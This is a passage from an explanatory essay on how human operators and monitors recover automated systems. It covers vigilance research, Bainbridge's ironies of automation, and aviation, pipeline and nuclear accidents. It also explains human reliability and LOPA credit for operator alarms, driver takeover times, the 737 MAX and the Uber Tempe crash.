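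*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a narrower use, in which a learned controller in the chemical industry kept a tank at the right level where a classic controller could not be used. Bye, a researcher at the Norwegian institute IFE, suggests that such a controller might be acceptable in a nuclear plant if its inputs and outputs were limited and the safety case rested on conventional shutdown systems. This suits a tank because the plant has a safe state that does not depend on the AI.

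### Where the calculation fails

A wrong model can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², but the monitor still uses 5 m/s² in its calculation. It starts braking only when the wall is 40 metres away, and the car hits the wall at 14 m/s. Calculating for the worst road would prevent this, but on a dry road the car would start braking 40 metres too early, and its driver might switch the system off.

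The monitor can also miss something important, as when the Cruise car lost track of the woman underneath it. A margin calculated from the car's own model of the scene would have left her out. Designers can sometimes allow for what a car cannot detect by assuming an obstacle is there, although no such simple assumption covers a person trapped underneath. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, for example, they can assume a wall just out of sight and limit the car to 24 m/s if a computer brakes instantly, or 16 m/s if a person takes two seconds to react.

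Some hazards have no usable formula. A bank balance is a number, but nobody has a reliable measure of how close an email is to misleading its reader or betraying a confidence. Adelard warns that goals written for autonomous AI are extremely prone to omissions, including ones that any human reader would fill in correctly.

Even when the hazard is clear, a single step may make recovery impossible. An agent that has put a client's medical records into a draft email can still delete them, but it cannot get them back once it sends the email. A monitor cannot intervene gradually as the danger approaches, so it has to check the email before it goes out.

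## What an operator must do to recover, and where it fails

Checking an email before it goes out often means asking a person to check it. Designers also turn to people when they cannot calculate a deadline for a computer to enforce. To bring a system back to a safe state, a person must:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. diagnose what state the system is in;
3. choose an action that will make it safe;
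4. carry out the action before a loss occurs.

All four steps must fit into the same limited time. If a tank bursts ten minutes after its valve sticks and the operator notices after eight, two minutes remain for everything else. An operator can perform every step competently and still be too late, so any numerical credit for operator recovery in a risk calculation has to cover the whole sequence. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) treats detecting errors and recovering from them as no less important than preventing them.

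### Noticing

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signs of submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a plain clock face whose pointer moved one step a second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw it. In results published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found a similar decline, though its size varies with the task.

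*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on industrial control, cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Mackworth's volunteers did better than that, still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But they had 24 signals an hour to look for, and a plant operator may go months without one.

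Even people who are fresh miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images, somewhat like luggage X-rays, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The volunteers also gave up each search sooner when targets were rare, because "nothing there" was almost always the right answer.

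Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff disputed this in 2007. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that many came from pressing the key too fast. Wolfe's group replied that the misses persisted with harder images, and later tested radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of breast cancers when the researchers mixed the test cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, but 12% when half the cases in a session were cancers. Hasty key presses are unlikely to explain that difference.

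Operators of a machine that nearly always works face the same problem. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch the system's occasional failures. They detected about 33% of them when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch detected failures well, so the others missed failures because their attention was divided.

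The researchers called this complacency, a word that Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki thought unfair. An operator cannot watch everything at once, so missing a failure does not prove that the operator checked too seldom. If an operator with other duties checks a gauge every 20 minutes, and a failure causes a loss after 10 minutes, the operator will notice half the failures too late, even with a perfect reading every time. For a designer, it makes little difference whether the operator was careless or sensibly busy. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the effect in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not remove it.

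Airline crews have made this error repeatedly. Strauch's 2017 review *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, describes three landings in which pilots left the speed to an automatic throttle and stopped checking it. In New York in 1984, a faulty throttle brought an airliner in 30 knots too fast, and it ran off the runway. Near Amsterdam in 2009, another faulty throttle let the speed fall from the selected 144 knots to 107, and the aircraft crashed. At San Francisco in 2013, a working throttle had switched to a mode that no longer controlled the speed, and the only sign was a small change on a display. Strauch, a former US accident investigator, points out that airlines everywhere read these reports and that identical errors are rare in aviation. This one recurred, so telling pilots to watch their speed was evidently not enough.

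Even an attentive operator cannot notice what the instruments do not measure. The lights that misled the Air Force operator did not measure the valve's position, and Leveson points to the same flaw in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After the reactor's main water pumps stopped, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close, and cooling water poured out. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

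The light was there because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. It was meant to inform operators about the valve, but it was wired to the command instead of to the valve's position. A hot drain pipe, falling coolant pressure and water collecting in the reactor building all pointed to a leak, but BTW Media notes that no instrument combined these signs into a direct reading of the valve's position or the amount of coolant left. The operators took about two hours and twenty-two minutes to stop the leak by closing another valve.

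The operators also missed plainer signs. Fourteen seconds into the accident, one operator saw that the emergency water pumps were running but missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the water in both pipes. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

### Diagnosing

An alarm alerts an operator that something needs attention but rarely identifies what. People who control a process by hand have a mental model of it that consists largely of predictions about what the process will do next. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this model. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has to act on very little information or take time they may not have to gather more.

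The operator's first guess then affects what they look for. Leveson describes *cognitive fixation*, in which people give too much weight to evidence that fits their first explanation and discount the rest. The opposite failure is to jump to a new explanation with each new alarm. She observes that people can tell only in hindsight whether someone should have dropped an explanation, since sticking to one often makes more progress than starting again.

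In 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and set off alarms in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the alarms came from a harmless break in the flow of oil, which can happen where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. Operators clear such a break by pumping harder. Strauch, who took part in the investigation, says they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the hole. They continued to believe their explanation for over 17 hours, until an employee at the site told them about the rupture. By then the pipe had spilled more than 800,000 gallons (about three million litres).

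The operators asked their supervisors for help, but the supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis. A second person adds little protection if they start from the first person's explanation.

Silence can also seem to confirm a mistake. Leveson recounts how an air traffic controller who had just started her shift called an aircraft and got no reply. She assumed it had already switched to the next controller's radio frequency. Her colleague had not mentioned the aircraft at handover, and the next controller did not ring to ask where it was. She took both as further evidence. In fact the aircraft was out of contact with everyone.

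Modes make diagnosis harder because the same input can have different effects in different modes. The crew of an Airbus A320 apparently entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but an earlier button press had changed the mode without their realising it. The autopilot instead set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit a mountain. In a simulator study of the A320, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that experienced pilots did not know that changing the runway could erase the altitude and speed limits they had already entered.

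Pilots usually check the results of their actions, so they catch many of the wrong ones. When the automation changes mode by itself, they have no action of their own to check. Leveson cites findings that the typical error in highly automated cockpits has shifted from doing the wrong thing to failing to do something necessary.

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice apparently blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed mode. The captain had left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), French investigators concluded that inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. It stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift,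 and all 228 people on board died. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the co-pilots never understood they were in a stall, DW reported. Yet a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Strauch thinks several speed and stall alarms sounding together interfered with their diagnosis. Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, explains that the stall warning falls silent when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, as it did for much of the descent. A pilot who lowered the nose then could raise the measured speed and set the warning off again, so the right action would seem to make things worse.

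Nobody knows which explanation, if any, the co-pilots had settled on, so calling this fixation would be speculation. FlightGlobal notes that much of the official account of the causes concerns human factors, and that some of it can never be certain. The evidence does show that a crew can hear an alarm without understanding it.

### Choosing an action

A stall warning also sounded on Colgan Air Flight 3407 as it approached Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. A device then pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, and the pilot pulled back against it. The aircraft crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The pilots had never trained with the device, and IEEE Spectrum describes pulling back as a natural reaction, though the opposite of what was needed. The crew would have done better to do nothing, because the device was already moving the column the right way.

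People also find it hard to abandon a plan. Leveson explains that the early signs in favour of a plan tend to be clear, while later signs against it are weaker and more ambiguous, particularly when conditions worsen gradually. Fatigue and stress make it harder to imagine how alternatives would turn out. People need a lot of evidence to justify a disruptive change of plan, such as a diversion that strands a planeload of passengers.

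In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, misunderstood a clearance and reprogrammed their navigation computer, which deleted the points along the route that they still had to pass. They spent some time trying to find one of these points on the computer, then turned back towards Cali by hand and hit a mountain. The official report blamed them for continuing the approach despite many cues against it, and for not reverting to basic radio navigation when the automation became confusing. Leveson objects that the report listed the confusing automation only as a contributing factor. A jury later assigned 25% of the responsibility to the two companies that supplied the navigation system and its data. The crew made a mistake by continuing, but the computer had removed information that might have made the mistake obvious.

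Lack of practice can impair this step more than it impairs physical control of the machine. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. People who work with AI systems may lose skills in a similar way.

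### Acting in time

In 1990, an A320 was approaching Bangalore, India, when one of its pilots selected a lower altitude. Leveson explains that the aircraft was probably within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, where entering a new one switched the autopilot into "open descent" mode. This mode idles the engines and controls speed only by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft had to descend steeply to keep its speed up.

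The pilot flying had turned off his flight director, a display that guides the pilot along the planned path, and assumed that his colleague would do the same. If both had been off, the automatic throttle would have maintained the speed. But the colleague's stayed on, and each pilot's display showed the status of only his own flight director. The pilot worked out what was wrong about ten seconds before impact. Jet engines need several seconds to build up thrust from idle, so it was too late to recover, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

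Automation can use up the time available for recovery before anyone knows there is a problem. When one of the four engines on a Boeing 747-SP lost power on a flight from Taipei to San Francisco, the autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust. When it could steer no further, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew eventually regained control and landed. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a failure in this way until it is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

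Experiments with drivers measure some of the delay. Strauch cites a simulator study by Larsson and colleagues in which drivers of highly automated cars, even those experienced with the technology, took considerably longer to brake for a car cutting in than drivers in manual control. Strand and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly to a sudden braking problem as the level of automation increased.

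Rushed manual control can itself create a hazard. On a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board, the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. When alarms showed the ship had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit to silence the alarms, then handed over to the second mate. He saw the ship turning too sharply, switched off the automatic system and steered by hand. A large ship responds slowly to its rudder, so someone who keeps increasing the correction until the ship responds will overcorrect. Each turn was larger than the last, until the ship leaned by 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt.

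The mate switched off the automation, as operators usually learn to do when it behaves strangely. But he then had to steer a ship that was already swinging, and he didn't know why it was.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why these failures tend to occur together. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation takes over the work that designers know how to specify. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
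2. People are bad at monitoring for rare faults.
3. Manual skills and knowledge of the process fade unless people use them and see the results, and the automation now does most of the work that would provide this practice.
4. Someone who is not controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it.
5. The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average and a lighter workload than average.

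So the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator will be when it stops. Bainbridge describes the resulting job as very boring but very responsible. At one plant, she says, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

She adds that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer processes more information, more quickly, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

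Leveson adds that the operator may have no independent way to make even that judgement, because the information often comes from the computer that the operator is supposed to monitor. In one nuclear plant, engineers replaced an alarm display with a digital version. The old display's screens went blank when it failed, but the new one's froze, so the operators did not realise at once that they had stopped receiving alarms. This is a common-cause failure, because a single fault disables both the equipment and the person meant to catch its failure. As one remedy, Bainbridge mentions wiring the most important readings directly to the operator's panel and using the computer's displays for detail.

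### How the argument has held up

The claim about leftover tasks still describes much of aviation. Strauch finds that designers keep adding functions because the technology allows it, and that training has not kept up. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. Neither the crew who crashed at San Francisco nor their instructors knew that the automatic throttle could stop controlling speed in the way it did.

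The evidence on monitoring is also fairly strong, though it shows a decline in performance rather than a collapse. Strauch cites an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation. However, Leveson cites experiments in which operators kept looking for trends during normal operation instead of waiting passively for alarms, as long as their displays showed enough detail.

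Casner's results suggest that Bainbridge was only partly right about skills. Pilots' ability to fly by hand held up better than she expected, but the thinking that manual flying requires did not. Accidents alone cannot show whether automation erodes skill, because automation can also hide a weakness that was there from the start. Strauch describes a captain who had failed two flight examinations before qualifying, so he may have had little skill to lose. He usually let the autopilot fly his landing approaches. In 1994, on an approach to Columbus, Ohio, in cloud and light snow, he let the speed fall too low and the aircraft stalled.

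Researchers still disagree about whether more automation always makes failures harder to handle. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported no such trade-off among professional operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulations. Experiments with laboratory volunteers may overstate the problem, since the volunteers have neither years of training nor colleagues beside them.

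When Bainbridge's paper appeared, the United States had two or three major airline accidents a year. Strauch wrote in 2017 that the country's last fatal airline jet accident had been in 2013. This improvement might seem to contradict Bainbridge altogether. Better hardware, procedures and training contributed to it, as did automatic warnings about terrain and other aircraft.

Flying can become safer even as operators become less prepared to recover. In an invented example, a manually controlled system enters a hazardous state 100 times a year and its operators fail to recover 1% of the time, which gives one loss a year. Automation cuts the entries to five a year, but the operators, now out of practice, fail 10% of the time. Losses fall by half, to one every two years, although the operators are ten times as likely to fail when they have to recover. A falling accident rate is therefore no reason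 to rely on operators more. Accident reports also leave out the emergencies that people resolved, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is an indispensable asset.

Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and will stay so as long as automation needs a person in reserve. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The airline whose aircraft crashed at San Francisco, however, discouraged its pilots from flying by hand. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. The pipeline operators had trained on a simulator, but the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture. Bainbridge also recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, and remarks that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest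 investment in training.

Her advice on when to rely on a person at all depends mainly on the time available.

| Situation | Bainbridge's advice |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | A person can shut it down after working out what is happening |
| The failure is faster, but not instant | Highly practised responses can buy time, with automatic help if there are too many actions |
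| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | Respond automatically, whatever the cost |

She writes that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response to the fastest failures is impossible and the consequences of a failure are unacceptable.

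## How much protection operator recovery can be counted for

Bainbridge would let a person shut down a process if the shutdown can wait several minutes. A designer who follows that advice still has to estimate how often the person will fail, because that rate determines how many other safeguards the plant needs.

### Putting a probability on a person

*Human reliability analysis* estimates the probability that someone will get a task wrong. The analyst breaks the task into steps, gives each an error probability based on conditions such as stress, the time available and the clarity of the cues, and combines these probabilities.

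Suppose an operator notices a fault with probability 0.9, then diagnoses it correctly with probability 0.9, chooses the right action with probability 0.95 and carries it out in time with probability 0.98. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.75, so recovery fails about one time in four even though no single step fails more than one time in ten. To recover nine times out of ten, an operator who was equally good at every step would have to succeed at each about 97.4% of the time.

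Many of the figures analysts use come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. Their method, THERP, includes estimates of the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the first clear signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
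| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement for this curve. The pipeline operators at Marshall held to a wrong diagnosis for over 17 hours, which is a reason to doubt the curve's lower end. One accident cannot refute a small probability, but extra time helps only if the crew gets evidence during that time that they are wrong.

Another method, HEART, starts with a basic error probability for the type of task and multiplies it for each adverse condition. Every condition has a maximum multiplier *M*. The analyst judges what share *A* of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the error probability by

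(M − 1) × A + 1.

The basic error probability for someone following a procedure to bring a system back to normal is 0.003. The maximum multiplier is 11 for a shortage of time and 17 for an unfamiliar situation. An analyst who sets *A* at 0.4 for time and 0.5 for unfamiliarity multiplies by 5 and by 9, and gets 0.135. A colleague who sets both at 0.1 gets about 0.016 for the same operator and alarm. The first result is nearly nine times the second, and only the analysts' judgement differs. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, warns in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that such methods require expert application and are subject to user error.

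### Credit for a protection layer

*Layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) covers both the operator and the rest of the plant. The analyst takes the yearly frequency of an initiating event, such as a valve sticking, and multiplies it by the failure probability of each *protection layer*, a safeguard that works independently of the others.

Suppose a cooling valve sticks 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm with probability 0.1, and a relief valve fails with probability 0.01. The plant then suffers a loss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

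Now the owners add a second alarm, which sounds in the same control room. If the analyst counts the operator's response to it as another layer with a failure probability of 0.1, the result falls to 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years. Most of that improvement is false, because an operator who has left the room or believes the first alarm is a malfunction will probably ignore the second as well. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, a second response that would fail with probability *N* by itself fails with probability (1 + *N*)/2 after the first has failed. Here that is 0.55, so the second alarm cuts losses by 45% instead of 90%.

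According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011), any protection layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, able to stop the event, kept in working order, and proven to achieve the failure probability that the analyst claims. The company relying on the layer must also document and audit all of this.

In Britain, the usual limit on how much protection companies can claim from operators follows from an accident at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank there and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the operators' level alarms relied on the same gauge. A separate high-level switch also failed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, by the Process Safety Leadership Group, then set out how companies should calculate the risk of another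 overflow. Companies may claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an operator's response to an ordinary alarm, and should claim a higher one if the operator will be under time pressure.

The 0.1 limit applies to the combined probability of failure of the sensor, the alarm, the operator, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. If the sensor and the valve each fail 3% of the time and the operator fails only 5% of the time, the total is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97), or about 0.106, which is over the limit.

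A company that wants to claim better than 0.1 must treat the alarm and the operator as a safety instrumented system. That system must meet a much stricter standard, and a specialist must assess each human step. The Leadership Group also accepts an industry recommendation that rules out claims better than 0.01 for any system that includes an operator's response. The 0.1 limit marks the boundary in the standard between ordinary control equipment and safety-rated equipment, and is not based on counts of how often operators fail.

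### When the credit disappears

An operator's response can be counted as protection only under conditions that many control rooms do not meet. Someone must always be present to respond. The alarm must have high priority and indicate the hazard clearly. The operator needs written instructions and regular practice, and must not depend on the sensor, valve or pump whose failure started the trouble.

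The operator must also have enough time to respond. The Leadership Group uses the example of a tank that is 20 metres tall, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. At that rate the level rises four centimetres a minute, so an alarm set 80 centimetres below the rim gives 20 minutes' warning. The operator might take a minute to notice the alarm and ten to work out what is wrong and what to do. A colleague might then take eight minutes to reach a hand-operated valve and three to close it. That response would take 22 minutes, so the tank would overflow before the valve was closed.

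Lowering the alarm by another 40 centimetres would give operators ten more minutes, but the company would lose 200 cubic metres of usable storage. The Leadership Group wants analysts to plan for the slowest likely response, including that of an experienced operator who has never seen this alarm, which may be true of every operator on a well-run site.

If an operator's own mistake started the event, the simplest approach is to give no credit for that operator's response to the alarm. In the sticking valve example, this would raise the estimated rate of losses to 0.001 a year if the operator had closed the valve by mistake.

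Companies often respond by adding a second person to check the first. How much this helps depends on what the checker can see that the first person could not. The Leadership Group sorts checks into four levels of dependence but leaves the numbers to specialists. The table applies THERP's formulas to a checker who would miss one error in 100 when working independently.

| Dependence on the first person | Situation | Chance of missing an error |
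|---|---|---|
| Low | The check uses separate information and looks for this kind of error | 0.06 |
| Moderate | The checker has a weak link to the first person | 0.15 |
| High | The checker is likely to make the same mistake | 0.5 |
| Complete | The checker has no way to notice what the first person missed | 1 |

Suppose a worker opens the wrong valve, then leads a colleague to it and asks whether it is open. The colleague correctly answers yes, and the check misses the error. If the worker forgets the valve, perhaps nobody will ask for a check. The worker may also take less care, knowing that somebody will check the work.

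### What companies claimed

After Buncefield, fuel companies sent their calculations to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these studies, seven of them in detail. They found that analysts usually took the operator's failure probability of 0.1 from the standard without supporting evidence. At 11 of the 15 sites, protection consisted of two level alarms, each with an operator's response, much as in the hypothetical plant above. Many of the studies did not show that their layers of protection were independent.

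One company multiplied its estimated risk by 0.2 because its staff had training and by 0.5 because the site had a fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues thought neither reduction was justified. Removing both makes the estimate ten times higher, although other figures in the study were too cautious. The company also assumed a 0.3 chance that its operators would fail to answer the gauge alarm, which the reviewers considered reasonable if the operators had nothing else to do.

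The reviewers called for better data and training for analysts. Even the flawed studies mostly made sensible recommendations, and 11 of them recommended a safety-rated system, typically one that closes the inlet valve automatically.

Practice outside this group varied widely. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others let them reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 100. Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues for some credit because instruments fail too, and a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. That is a reasonable argument against a blanket rule of no credit for operators, but it doesn't support a factor of 100.

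### How well anyone has tested the numbers

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British assessors to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks with known error rates. The assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method. About 72% of their estimates fell within a factor of ten of the real rate. That is better than guesswork, but with a tenfold margin, an estimate of 0.1 could mean a real rate anywhere from 0.01 to 1, which is certain failure.

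A later international study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. The predictions differed considerably between methods and also depended on how each team of analysts applied its method.

Checking an operator's assumed reliability at a particular plant is harder still. For a piece of equipment, the average failure probability is roughly its yearly rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests, in years. A relief valve that develops a hidden failure once in 50 years, and that technicians test annually, has an average failure probability of about 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, notes that it is difficult to establish whether an operator stays as reliable as the first estimate assumed.

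Drills are the closest thing to a test of operator recovery. But an operator would have to pass 29 in a row before a company could be 95% confident that the failure probability was below 0.1, because someone who fails one time in ten has about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing them all. Showing that it was below 0.01 would take 299 passes in a row. Drills may also overstate an operator's reliability, because real alarms of this kind may come years apart and an operator who expects a drill is more alert than one in the middle of a quiet night shift.

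Leveson raises a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. She argues that operators who supervise automation do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system, not just through random error. A gauge that misleads one operator is likely to mislead the next, so an error probability averaged over ordinary days is a poor guide to the day the gauge is wrong. She would judge risk by how strongly the system's controls enforce its safety limits. That method gives a company no figure to compare with its target, but her objection is a reason to distrust a small error probability when every operator relies on the same display.

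### How long drivers take to regain control

Driving has much better data on how long people need. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. In each study, drivers of automated cars had to take control after a warning or an event on the road. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

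Some of this spread arises because people take longer when they have more time. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same studies indicate that other differences matter more for safety.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.2 seconds longer |
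| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.0 second shorter |
| Audible warning instead of a purely visual one | 1.4 seconds shorter |
| Any warning instead of none | 0.6 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but take over more readily.

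As with the braking car, a time limit has to allow for slow reactions. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3, and follow a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of slow responses. One driver in ten would take more than 4.4 seconds, one in 100 more than 7, and one in 1,000 about 10 or more. About 6% would miss a five-second limit, even though it is nearly twice the average. If another 5% of drivers never responded, more than 10% would fail to take over in time, and the driver would no longer meet even the modest standard for an operator answering an alarm.

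The published averages leave out drivers who did not respond. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and many tested the same person repeatedly, which makes people faster. Drivers could therefore take longer to respond to a real surprise, although real danger may also make them react faster. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond, so safety does not depend entirely on choosing the right amount of time.

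Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a research review, finds that the factors that slow a takeover also affect how well people drive afterwards, as do trust in the automation, fatigue and alcohol. Zhang and colleagues add that a quick response can be a bad one, because drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard in some studies.

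### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software used one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it with a procedure they already knew.

On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

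The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that when Boeing tested its assumption in the simulator, it made the aircraft's nose go down as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots did not get the stall warning or the alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings that this failure would also cause. Both accident crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with such alerts. In LOPA terms, the initiating event and the recovery were not independent, because the bad sensor both set off MCAS and made the diagnosis harder.

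Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, a delay that Boeing judged would be catastrophic in flight.

The assumption also lowered the reliability required of MCAS. Since Boeing expected pilots to recover, it classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", a category that regulators tolerate about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "catastrophic" failure, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. If false activations occurred at the "major" limit and every unrecovered one caused a crash, pilots could fail to recover no more than once in 10,000 activations without exceeding the "catastrophic" limit. Aviation rules do not state the credit for pilot recovery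 in this way, but that failure rate is a thousandth of the one in ten that is normally the best a company may claim at the fuel depots.

Operators can recover from such a fault. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface, but only after MCAS had pushed the nose down several times. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instructed airlines to tell pilots about the procedure. It also estimated that, without a design change, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If only 90 in 100 did, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes.

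Boeing's eventual redesign compares two sensors, limits MCAS to one activation each time the nose rises too high, and ensures that pilots can overpower it. These changes make a false activation rarer and easier to survive, so safety depends less on how quickly the crew diagnoses it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

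The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it did not predict her path correctly. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is less than a third of the shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues collected.

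The alert therefore gave the driver no usable time, so recovery depended entirely on her watching the road. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

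A LOPA analyst would have had trouble crediting this driver as a protection layer even before the trip began. Her task was to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, so nobody was auditing this layer. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, which left the driver as the last safeguard against the automation's mistakes.

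### The Texas City refinery

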